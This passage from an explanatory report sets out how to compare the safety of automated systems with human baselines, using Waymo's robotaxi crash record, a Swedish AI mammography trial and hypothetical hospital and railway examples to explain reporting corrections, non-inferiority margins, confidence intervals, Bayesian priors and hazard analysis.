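The comparison also has to be based on the same kind of harm for automated and manual driving. Towing is a poor measure of severity because a company may tow a robotaxi with a damaged sensor when a person would have driven the car home. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found 791 crashes in federal reports in which only the automated vehicle was towed, and 159 in which only the other party's vehicle was.

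Injuries are a better measure, but many robotaxis are empty when they crash, whereas a car with a human driver always has someone in it who could be hurt. In Jang's sample of more serious crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Putting fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the computer drives better. Comparing how often airbags deploy can help separate the effect of empty cars from that of better driving, because Waymo says its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

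Because many baselines are defensible, a developer could try several and publish the one that makes its system look safest. Scanlon and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the baseline, including its data sources, outcomes and adjustments, before the fleet has driven many miles.

### Crashes the police never hear about

American robotaxi companies have had to report even very minor crashes to the federal government, although a 2025 change raised the threshold. Human drivers often settle a minor crash between themselves without reporting it. Comparing the two sets of reports directly therefore makes human drivers look safer than they are.

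The usual correction for unreported crashes is to divide the reported rate by the share of crashes that people report. If the reported rate is 2.0 crashes per million miles and 32% of crashes go unreported, then 2.0 is 68% of the true rate, which is 2.0/(1 − 0.32) ≈ 2.9. Adding 32% to the reported rate gives 2.6, which is too low.

This correction can reverse a result. If a system has 2.3 crashes per million miles, all of them reported, its crash rate is 15% higher than the uncorrected human rate but 22% lower than the corrected one. The system is safer only if more than 13% of human crashes go unreported. A developer should publish that break-even figure, because it shows how much the conclusion depends on the correction.

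The 32% figure is a national estimate for non-fatal injury crashes from a 2023 report for NHTSA. Scanlon and colleagues used it to correct the 2022 rates at which vehicles were involved in injury crashes on surface streets.

| Place | Reported rate per million miles | Corrected rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.21 | 1.76 |
| Maricopa County (Phoenix) | 1.24 | 1.81 |
| Los Angeles County | 1.54 | 2.26 |
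| San Francisco County | 3.98 | 5.82 |

The corrected rates are slightly lower than simple division would give, partly because the researchers assumed that police record every fatal crash. They applied the same national correction everywhere, although reporting habits differ between places. They recommend comparing a system against both columns so that readers can see the range.

The correction for crashes that only damage property is much less certain. According to Scanlon and colleagues, the NHTSA report used telephone surveys, insurance records and other sources to estimate that about 60% of these crashes go unreported. Waymo cites the same report for 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. A Virginia Tech study, *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data* (2016), led to an estimate of 84%, based on recordings of volunteers' driving. Correcting for these shares means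 multiplying the reported rate by 2.5, 3.3 or 6.25. With injury crashes included, Scanlon and colleagues got a national rate of 8.9 per million miles using 60% and 19.8 using 84%.

Researchers can avoid the correction by recording human drivers directly. Cruise's *Human ridehail crash rate benchmark* describes a University of Michigan study of 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving, which Cruise and its owner, General Motors, supported. In their 2023 write-up of the study, Flannagan and colleagues reported 64.9 crashes per million miles in San Francisco. Scanlon and colleagues estimated only 10.5 to 17.6 for the same city from corrected police records. They couldn't tell how much of the gap came from their own corrections and how much from the Michigan team counting smaller bumps. A fleet with 30 crashes per million miles would crash less than half as often as human drivers by the Michigan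 figure, but at least 70% more often by the police figures.

Another approach keeps the human figures unchanged and removes minor crashes from the robotaxi figures. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did this in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. They read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met this standard, even counting the doubtful cases. They compared Waymo's crashes in this group with a human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

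This method is independent of the robotaxi companies' benchmarks, but it relies on accounts those companies wrote. Jang had a language model apply a similar test to 2,450 crashes. In 46% of the crashes where another part of the report named a police agency, the model judged the crash not reportable and the written account never mentioned the police. If accounts leave out such facts, the method may count too few robotaxi crashes. But police may attend minor robotaxi crashes that they would have ignored between ordinary cars, so the size of the error is unclear.

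Serious crashes are easier to compare because people report a larger share of them, and Scanlon and colleagues recommend using them where possible. But when San Francisco's health department compared hospital and police records, it found no police report for 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants and 28% of severely injured pedestrians.

Minor crashes are also a poor guide to fatal ones. On the freeways in the 2025 study, rear-end collisions made up about half of police-reported crashes but less than a quarter of fatal ones. A system could prevent most rear-end collisions without doing much to reduce deaths.

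### Simulating an attentive driver

One of the two main ways to estimate how a careful driver would perform is to adjust the overall crash rate. Goodall, a transport researcher, did this using naturalistic driving studies, which show how much more often people crash when they are tired or distracted, for example. Scanlon and colleagues report Goodall's result that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash at about two-thirds of the overall rate. If the overall rate is 3.0 crashes per million miles, the careful driver's rate is 2.0. A system with a rate of 2.4 would crash 20% less often than the average driver but 20% more often than the careful one. Goodall's ratio is for crashes serious enough to report to the police, and it may not hold for deaths, in which drunk driving probably plays a larger part.

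The other way is to simulate a careful driver in a particular conflict, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Waymo uses a reference-driver model called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"). The researchers put the model and the automated system in the same situation and compare the outcomes. They don't need to know how many miles sober people drive, but they have to decide how quickly an attentive person reacts.

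A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. The driver brakes at 7 m/s² after the reaction time in the first column.

| Reaction time | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.75 seconds | The car stops just before the pedestrian |
| 1.0 second | It hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h |
| 1.5 seconds | It hits the pedestrian at about 42 km/h |
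| 2.0 seconds | It hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h, before braking begins |

An automated car that hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h does better than a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and worse than one who takes 1 second. A developer could change the result of the comparison by adding half a second to the modelled driver's reaction time, which is well within the range a reader might accept as normal. Measuring the reaction time from a later moment has the same effect, for example from when the pedestrian enters the road instead of when they turn towards it.

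The developer should take reaction times from measurements of attentive people in similar situations and test a range of them, because a single value leaves out the variation between drivers. If half of attentive drivers would stop in time and half would hit the pedestrian at 42 km/h, a model with an average reaction time describes neither group.

A reference-driver model is also a poor guide to how often conflicts arise. A careful driver who sees children near the road might slow down and so prevent an emergency. If the simulation begins when a child runs out, with the human driver and the automated car at the same speed, it leaves out the effect of this caution. The starting speed is therefore as important an assumption as the reaction time.

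### The baseline in hard conditions

Human performance varies greatly with conditions. In *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo examined fatal crashes in the 50 most populous American urban areas, using location data from vehicles to estimate how much people drove at different times. They found that driving on weekend nights was 6.2 times as risky as driving on weekdays in daylight. Comparing a taxi fleet that works mostly at night with the human average for all hours would therefore make the fleet look far more dangerous than it is. But some of the extra risk at night probably comes from drunk drivers, so the figure doesn't measure how well a sober person drives in the dark.

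Many conditions have no baseline. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, 41% of Waymo's reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human drivers' crashes. Without mileage figures for darkness, we can't tell whether the robotaxis have more trouble in the dark or just do more of their driving at night.

In the earlier example of the hospital alarm aid, the share of correct decisions fell from 80% to 40% when the advice was misleading. But the misleading cases involve unusual patients, whom nurses may also find difficult. If unaided nurses were right in only 30% of these cases, 40% would be an improvement. A hospital that had measured only the nurses' overall accuracy could not tell whether the aid made decisions in these cases better or worse.

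A baseline measured in good conditions can also set a standard that no person could meet in bad ones. Suppose a train travelling at 160 km/h needs about a kilometre to stop. The driver may see an obstacle from that far away on a clear day, but only from 200 metres in thick fog. An automated system can detect it from 300 metres in the same fog. The system looks far worse than the driver on a clear day, but it does slightly better than the driver in fog. Neither can prevent the collision in fog. Even if braking began immediately, the train would hit the obstacle at over 140 km/h with the driver and over 130 km/h with the system. Slowing down in fog would do far more good than detecting the obstacle 100 metres sooner.

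Hard cases are rare, so a random sample will contain too few of them. A hospital can search its archives for patients with unusual drugs or faulty sensor readings and ask nurses to assess those cases without the aid. The nurses should see them mixed with ordinary cases, because they would be more suspicious than usual if every chart were strange. A railway can test drivers in simulated fog, and an airline can give its crews the same instrument faults it plans to test with the automation. Researchers should also record how often each condition occurs in real work, because a test with extra hard cases doesn't show how common they are.

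## Comparing overall results: how much evidence is needed

Once a developer has a claim and a manual baseline, they can compare the number of harms under automated and manual operation. But serious harm is rare, so the counts are usually small, and small counts vary a lot by chance. The developer therefore has to work out which differences the data rule out. Two examples show how to do this: a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening with about 106,000 women, and the record of Waymo's robotaxis over about 271 million miles.

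### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a hospital tries its alarm aid on 1,000 patients and 14 die, compared with 10 of 1,000 similar patients whose nurses work without it. The p-value is about 0.4, meaning that if the aid made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 40% of such trials. The difference is not statistically significant, but the supplier cannot conclude from this that the aid is as safe as unaided care.

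The death rate with the aid is 1.4 times the rate without it, and the 95% confidence interval for this ratio (roughly, the true values that are plausible given the data) runs from 0.6 to 3.2. The aid might prevent more than a third of deaths or triple them, so the data don't show that it is at least as safe as working without it. A smaller trial would be even less likely to find a significant difference, so a regulator who accepted "no significant difference" as proof of safety would reward developers for collecting little data.

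A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the new way of working is worse by at least the margin, and the developer has to rule this out. To do so, the upper confidence limit for the ratio must fall below the threshold set by the margin, which is 1.20 for a margin of 20%. The hospital's aid fails this test by a long way. The table shows how to read other results with the same margin.

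| 95% confidence interval for the ratio of harm | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.90 | Safer than manual operation |
| 0.85 to 1.15 | Non-inferior, but perhaps no safer |
| 1.04 to 1.16 | Non-inferior, although it is more dangerous |
| 0.75 to 1.60 | Inconclusive |
| 1.25 to 1.60 | Worse by more than the margin |

The third row is uncomfortable because, with enough data, a developer can prove that a system does more harm than people do and still pass. The margin therefore has to be an increase in harm that someone is prepared to defend to the people exposed to it.

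Showing safety within a tighter margin requires observing many more harmful events. The precision of the ratio depends on the number of these events, and hardly at all on how many patients are unharmed. If each of two equal groups has *d* events, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is √(2/*d*). Suppose the system is exactly as safe as people and the developer wants an 80% chance of passing. For a margin *m*, each group then needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln(1 + *m*))² events. That is about 470 events for a margin of 20%, 1,730 for 10% and 6,600 for 5%.

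The sample claim for the alarm aid allowed deaths to increase by up to 5%. If 10 patients in 1,000 die, testing that claim would take about 660,000 patients in each group. A real hospital would have to allow a larger increase or count something more common than death, such as emergency transfers to intensive care.

Running a trial carelessly makes a false pass more likely. If some nurses in the aided group ignore the aid and some in the other group borrow it, the groups become more alike. This makes it harder for the developer to show a benefit in an ordinary trial, but it can help the developer pass a non-inferiority trial. Checking the results repeatedly as data accumulate, and stopping at the first success, also raises the chance of a false pass. Five checks more than double it, unless the analyst sets a stricter threshold for each check.

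### The mammography trial

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI could make some of the second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and helped them detect cancers. At least one radiologist still read every examination, so this was assisted operation.

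The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Some grow after the examination, but others were missed by the readers. The protocol set a non-inferiority margin of 20%.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit of 1.18 is below the margin of 1.20, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

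The trial passed narrowly. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. By the usual approximation, two more in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit above 1.20. Even if AI really reduces interval cancers by 12%, a trial with this many events had only about an even chance of passing.

A 20% worsening would mean one extra interval cancer for about every 2,800 women screened. Radiologists did 44% less reading with the AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Patients and health services have to judge whether the reduced workload would justify that many extra cancers, and they can use the statistics only to see how large a worsening remains possible.

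The trial's most favourable result was for sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the higher sensitivity did not come with more false alarms.

The interval cancer rate is a better measure of safety than sensitivity, because finding harmless cancers raises sensitivity without lowering the interval cancer rate. Based on the reported percentages, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, or 76 more, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared later in the AI group. Random groups of equal size should have had similar numbers of cancers, so the drop in interval cancers leaves about 65 of the extra cancers unexplained. AI may have found some of them years before they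 would have caused symptoms, which could save lives. Others might never have caused harm, and chance may account for some of the difference.

Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer of the more worrying interval cancers in the AI group than in the control group. The AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers against 89, and 38 against 48 that were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced. These comparisons are descriptive, but they make it less likely that using AI prevented mild misses while adding serious ones.

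### What the trial could not show about the AI's mistakes

A randomised trial measures the net effect. The fall from 93 interval cancers to 82 could mean that AI prevented 11 and caused none, or that it prevented 41 and caused 30, for example by sending a difficult examination to only one radiologist when a second would have spotted the tumour. In the second case, the old system was safer for some women, and a hospital that could identify them could give them a second reader.

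If such a group were small, it would barely change the overall result. Suppose 1% of women have a feature that misleads the software and triples their rate of interval cancer. Among the 53,000 women in the AI group, this would add about two cases.

The researchers did compare some subgroups. Dense breast tissue can hide tumours on an X-ray, and in women with extremely dense breasts sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). This is reassuring about dense tissue, but the software may give good or bad advice about women in this group, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when the advice is bad. To learn that, researchers would have to identify the examinations that the software misjudged and find out how radiologists would have read them without it.

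### What a clean record proves

Nobody has randomly assigned journeys to robotaxis and human drivers on a similar scale. Evidence on driving comes mainly from counting crashes per mile driven, and a new fleet may not have had any fatal crashes yet.

A record with no deaths still gives an upper limit on the death rate. Suppose fatal crashes occur independently at an average rate of λ per mile. The probability of having none in *n* miles is then *e*^(−λ*n*). The upper 95% confidence limit is the rate at which this probability is only 5%, so *e*^(−λ*n*) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives λ*n* = 2.996, so the limit is about 3/*n*. If none of 300 patients dies, the same rule gives an upper limit on the death rate of about 1 in 100.

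*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, uses an equivalent formula to calculate how far automated cars would have to drive. It treats each mile as a trial with a probability *R* of no failure, so the confidence after *n* miles without a failure is *C* = 1 − *R*^*n*. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher takes 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

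The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Fleets safer than human drivers would also often fail the test. A fleet twice as safe would average 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of having none. A fleet ten times as safe would have a 74% chance of having none.

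Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for two other questions, using a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for comparison.

| What the developer wants to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for people, if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
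| The rate is 20% lower than for people, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row comes from *n* = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ))², where *n* is the required mileage, λ₀ is the human rate and λ is the system's rate. The required mileage grows quickly as the two rates approach each other. If the system's death rate is 5% lower than the human rate, it is 215 billion miles.

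They noted that a non-inferiority test could need fewer miles if the cars were in fact safer than people. By their formula, a fleet whose death rate is really 20% lower than that of human drivers would need about 5 billion miles to show that its rate is at most 10% higher than theirs. That is less than half of 11 billion miles but still far beyond any test programme.

These figures treat the human death rate as fixed and known, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week and could cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But it reached that scale by carrying passengers, so most of the evidence came after release.

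### Waymo's results over 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company reports that they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death (55 fewer) and 82% fewer crashes involving any injury (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

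We can calculate the crash counts from these figures. The unrounded reduction for serious-injury crashes is 94.8%, so human drivers would have had 55/0.948 ≈ 58, and Waymo had 3. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
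| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals come from the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. A fleet that has 3 crashes might have a long-run average as low as 0.62 over the same distance, in which case it would have 3 or more crashes only 2.5% of the time. The average might also be as high as 8.8, in which case it would have 3 or fewer crashes only 2.5% of the time. Dividing these two averages by 58 gives ratios of 0.01 and 0.15, or reductions of 99% and 85%.

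These results would satisfy any reasonable non-inferiority margin, because even the worst end of each interval is far below the human rate. But they don't establish the tenfold improvement, or 90% reduction, that Families for Safe Streets wants. The estimated reduction in serious-injury crashes is more than 90%, but the interval includes reductions as small as 85%. For all injury crashes, the whole interval is below 90%.

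The precision of a comparison between Waymo and human crash rates is limited by the number of Waymo crashes, which is much the smaller count. An earlier, independent study by Teoh and colleagues compared 64 driverless Waymo crashes in 50 million miles with about 900,000 human crashes in 222 billion. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio of crash rates is √(1/64 + 1/900,000), and the second term contributes almost nothing, so cutting the human data to a hundredth of its size would leave the confidence interval practically unchanged. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* objected that Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the human total, but 64 crashes are enough to detect a difference as large as the one the study found.

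The calculation assumes that the human benchmark is right. An error in the benchmark could shift the whole interval without widening it. Waymo did not mention this assumption in its September 2026 announcement, where it called the data "unequivocal" and said that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. The 841 is an estimate of crashes, and chance alone gives it a range of roughly 810 to 870. It also includes a correction for unreported human crashes, without which it would be about 510.

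### Why the same miles reveal little about deaths

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough to expect a statistically significant result. In the data that Teoh and colleagues collected, human drivers in the same urban areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or one for every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have about 6 fatal crashes in 271 million miles. The number for human drivers on Waymo's routes may be lower, because nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes were on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, and people are less likely to die at low speeds. RAND's national death rate would give about 3 deaths over the same distance.

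The next table shows the 95% interval for the ratio of Waymo's fatal crash rate to that of human drivers, for different numbers of fatal crashes. A ratio above 1 means that Waymo's cars are more dangerous.

| Fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars | If people would have had 6 | If people would have had 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.61 | 0 to 1.23 |
| 1 | 0.00 to 0.93 | 0.01 to 1.86 |
| 2 | 0.04 to 1.20 | 0.08 to 2.41 |
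| 3 | 0.10 to 1.46 | 0.21 to 2.92 |

One crash more or less, or a different benchmark, can change the conclusion. The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes doesn't show whether deaths fell, because it combines deaths with a much larger number of serious injuries. All 3 of Waymo's crashes in that category could have been fatal without changing the published figure. The count could also rise, since Waymo leaves a case as "unknown" when it can't obtain the police report.

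Waymo offers some indirect evidence. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated each one with their software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that Waymo's cars could prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause. The study can't show whether the cars would cause new kinds of fatal crashes, because its sample contained only crashes that human drivers had.

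### How well Waymo's figures stand up

Waymo counts its own miles, builds the benchmark and publishes the result. In defense of this arrangement, it says that federal rules require it to report the crashes, that outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation, and that peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. These are good reasons to trust the arithmetic but weaker reasons to trust the choice of benchmark. Two studies using other methods help to check that choice.

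Teoh and colleagues, in a study for IIHS, the insurers' institute, found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, with an interval from 60% to 75%, and 81% fewer injury crashes. They relied on Waymo's mileage but not its benchmark. Jang avoided using mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all operators. The types that had fallen most in Waymo's own analysis also made up an unusually small share of driverless crashes. This is consistent with Waymo's results but can't confirm the size of the reductions.

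Insurance claims are a third source of evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises a study in which Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims for human drivers. The driverless cars had 9 property damage claims and 2 injury claims, which were 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with people driving recent models, so modern safety equipment explains little of the advantage. Claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police. But Waymo took part in this study too, and liability claims can miss crashes that a robotaxi provoked but for which someone else was legally liable.

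The San Francisco benchmark deserves the most scrutiny. Waymo estimates that people have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the mix of San Francisco streets that its cars use. Teoh and colleagues put the figure at 1.27 for the wider urban area, which includes Oakland, without correcting for unreported crashes. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes in Waymo's overall comparison but only 30% of the miles. Leaving the city out reduces the overall improvement from 82% to about 73%. Even with their lower benchmark, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had about 75% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, although their data included only five Waymo injury crashes there.

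The overall result also holds under assumptions less favorable to the automated system. The next table first removes the correction for unreported injury crashes, then replaces the average driver with Goodall's careful driver, who crashes at two-thirds of the average rate.

| Comparison | Expected injury crashes | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | about 700 | 183 | 74% |
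| Also comparing with careful drivers | about 460 | 183 | about 60% |

The last row probably makes Waymo look worse than it is, because it is calculated as if people reported every injury crash. Goodall's ratio may not fit injury crashes exactly, but the result would reverse only if the ratio were badly wrong.

### Streets, hours and empty miles

Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive. Its benchmark excludes freeways and adjusts for the areas where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. Within an area, the cars may keep to slower or simpler streets than people do, which would make the benchmark too high. If they do more of their driving late at night, when people crash more often, the missing adjustment makes the comparison less favorable to Waymo. None of the cities gets much snow, so the results don't support a claim about driving in snow.

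The result also depends on how exposure is measured. Jang found that 52% of driverless cars that crashed were empty. If half of Waymo's miles are also driven empty, counting only miles with a passenger would double its injury crash rate, from 18% of the human benchmark to about 36%. This comparison is fairer for someone choosing between a robotaxi and their own car, but human taxis drive empty too. Waymo does not publish its mileage by occupancy, so nobody outside the company can calculate this rate accurately.

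Waymo's cars can also request advice from human staff in unusual situations. The crash record therefore reflects those staff as well as the software, and a company with the same software but fewer or slower advisers might not match it. The results also don't apply to Waymo's competitors. Most of them don't publish their mileage, so their crash rates can't be calculated, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out. Companies with good records have more reason to publish, so the available figures probably make the industry look safer than it is.

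### Pooling different versions of the software

The 271 million miles combine many versions of Waymo's software and hardware, so good overall results could hide a bad recent release. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent, that splitting them by version would weaken the statistics, and that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' versions of features such as automatic emergency braking.

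Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes after 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported the same reduction after 220 million. The second total includes the miles in the first, so the overall percentage could stay the same even if the reduction was different over the most recent miles.

Subtracting one of Waymo's running totals from the next gives the result for the miles driven in between. Waymo's estimate of injury crashes avoided rose from 707 in March 2026 to 841 in June. An earlier edition of Waymo's data page gives the crash rates behind the March estimate. Together, these figures imply that human drivers would have had roughly 160 injury crashes over the newest 51 million miles, compared with just under 30 for Waymo's cars. That is a reduction of a little over 80%, so there is no sign that the cars became more dangerous. The calculation is rough because the published figures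 are rounded and Waymo may revise older data between updates.

A quarter can include several releases. Suppose one release makes the cars as dangerous as human drivers, and the fleet drives 8 million miles on it, which takes about two weeks. Serious-injury crashes would become almost 20 times as frequent, yet there would be an 18% chance that none happened in those two weeks. Injury crashes of all kinds would reveal the problem sooner, because there would be about 30 instead of the usual 5. But if the release doubled the risk only in heavy rain, even the number of injury crashes might look normal.

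For this reason, the pooled crash record cannot by itself justify a new release. Waymo evaluates each candidate version against separate criteria before release, and uses the crash record to check whether that process works.

### Combining prior evidence with miles driven

Before a system has driven far, its developer usually knows something about it from simulations, track tests or earlier versions. Bayesian methods include this knowledge in the calculation. The analyst starts with a "prior", a probability distribution for the crash rate based on this earlier evidence, and updates it as the miles accumulate.

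For rare crashes, a prior can conveniently be expressed as imaginary driving experience. Suppose a sceptic treats a new fleet as if it had already had 2 fatal crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 2. An optimist, impressed by the simulations, treats it as if it had had 2 over a distance in which human drivers would have had 4. In real driving, the fleet then has 1 fatal crash over a distance in which human drivers would have had 3. Each analyst adds this real experience to the imaginary experience.

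| | Fleet's fatal crashes | People's fatal crashes | Estimated ratio | Probability that the fleet is more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0.60 | 12% |
| Optimist | 2 + 1 = 3 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0.43 | 3% |

If the regulator requires 95% confidence that the fleet is no more dangerous than human drivers, the optimist would approve it and the sceptic would not, although both saw the same crash. With data on hundreds of crashes, the choice between their priors would hardly matter. Deaths are rarer, so the prior may decide the result. The developer should therefore choose and justify the prior before seeing the data, and also report the result under a more sceptical one.

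Bayesian methods can also share information between cities and software versions. Jang built such a model for insurers, using 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. It treats the crash rate as a product of an overall level, local driving conditions, a city effect and a software effect. A further term allows for a version doing unusually badly in one city. There is little data for any one combination of city and version, so the model pulls each estimate towards the average. This partial pooling predicted crashes much better than modelling each city separately.

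A credibility weight between 0 and 1 measures how much a city's own record counts towards its estimate. In a simplified version of the model, the weight is *N*τ²/(*N*τ² + 1), where *N* is the number of crashes in the city and τ measures how much cities differ. The weights for whole cities were between 0.12 and 0.46. With these weights, a city with twice the average crash rate would get an estimate only 9% to 38% above average. The weights depend partly on judgement. Jang first tried a standard prior for the differences between cities, but its predictions for new cities were too wide to be useful, so the final model uses a narrower prior.

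Partial pooling assumes that cities and versions are similar unless the data strongly indicate otherwise. When chance explains most of the variation, this prevents false alarms. But if one city has a type of junction that the software misreads, partial pooling will treat much of that city's excess in crashes as chance, and the estimate for the city will be too low until more crashes have occurred there.

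## Finding the conditions in which the system is unreliable

A city's crash records will eventually reveal a junction that the software misreads, but only after people have crashed there. Evaluators can find many such weaknesses sooner by listing the conditions likely to cause failures and testing each one separately. No single method finds all of these conditions, because a method that is good at finding broken parts can miss failures that occur when every part works but the system misinterprets its surroundings.

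### Kinds of failure condition

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Announced fault | A robotaxi's roof sensor stops working, and the car reports the fault and pulls over |
| Silent failure | An alarm aid rates a patient as stable because a drug is keeping the heart rate low |
| Operation outside the design domain | A shuttle approved for dry roads is still carrying passengers when snow begins |
| Changed inputs | A hospital buys monitors that average their readings over a longer period than the ones the model learned from |
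| Rare demanding event | A police officer waves traffic through a red light |
| One cause that disables a whole fleet | A mobile network fails and cuts every robotaxi off from its remote staff |
| Operator who is tired, absent or overloaded | One night nurse gets alarms from six patients within a minute |

The kinds overlap. A flooded road may be outside the design domain, and it also causes a silent failure if the car doesn't recognise the water. Combinations of conditions matter too. A nurse with six alarms may cope if the aid is right about all of them, but not if it is wrong about one.

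Causes of failure that affect a whole fleet at once need particular attention because manual operation rarely has an equivalent. Suppose each of 1,000 human drivers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a certain mistake on a given day, so that on average one driver makes it each day. If 1,000 cars share the same software, and a condition the software can't handle occurs on one day in 1,000, the long-run average is the same, but all 1,000 cars fail on the same day. Remote staff and emergency services that could deal with one stranded car a day may be unable to deal with 1,000 at once.

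### Tracing hazards through the design

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system. For each part, engineers list the ways it can fail, what would happen next and whether anyone would notice. Many teams then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. In the hospital alarm aid, the clip that measures blood oxygen might fall off the patient's finger. A team might score this 5 for severity, 6 for frequency and 2 for difficulty of detection, because the screen goes blank, which makes 60. A clip that stays on but reads too high might score 9, 2 and 8, which makes 144, so the team would fix that failure first even though it is rarer.

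The scores are only rough judgements. FMEA also usually considers one failed part at a time, and it helps little when no part has failed. It would probably miss the patient whose drug hides a decline, because the sensors, software and screen all work.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the accidents to prevent. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the operation, including the people. They then consider four ways in which each control action could be dangerous. For a robotaxi that has to pull over, these might be:

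- **Not acting:** the car drives on after a passenger has collapsed.
- **Acting in the wrong situation:** the car stops beside a cycle lane, and a passenger opens a door into a cyclist's path.
- **Acting too early, too late or in the wrong order:** the car unlocks its doors before it has stopped.
- **Acting for too short or too long a time:** the car moves off while a passenger is still getting out.

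The cycle-lane case resembles a real lawsuit. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that a badly injured San Francisco cyclist sued Waymo. She alleged that one of its cars had pulled over in a no-stopping zone next to a cycle lane and that a passenger had opened a door into her path, despite the car's "Safe Exit" system. An accident like this could happen even if every part of the car was working.

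STPA does not estimate how often a hazard will arise, and its results depend on what the analysts know. A team that has never seen police cars weave across a freeway to slow traffic may not consider that situation.

In their guidance on safety cases, Hawkins and colleagues require the developer to analyse dangerous situations that arise from the system's decisions and surroundings, and to analyse failures in its design separately. The developer also has to justify the claim that the list of dangerous situations is complete enough, and show that the system can recognise when it is leaving the conditions it was built for.

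### Hazards without a fault

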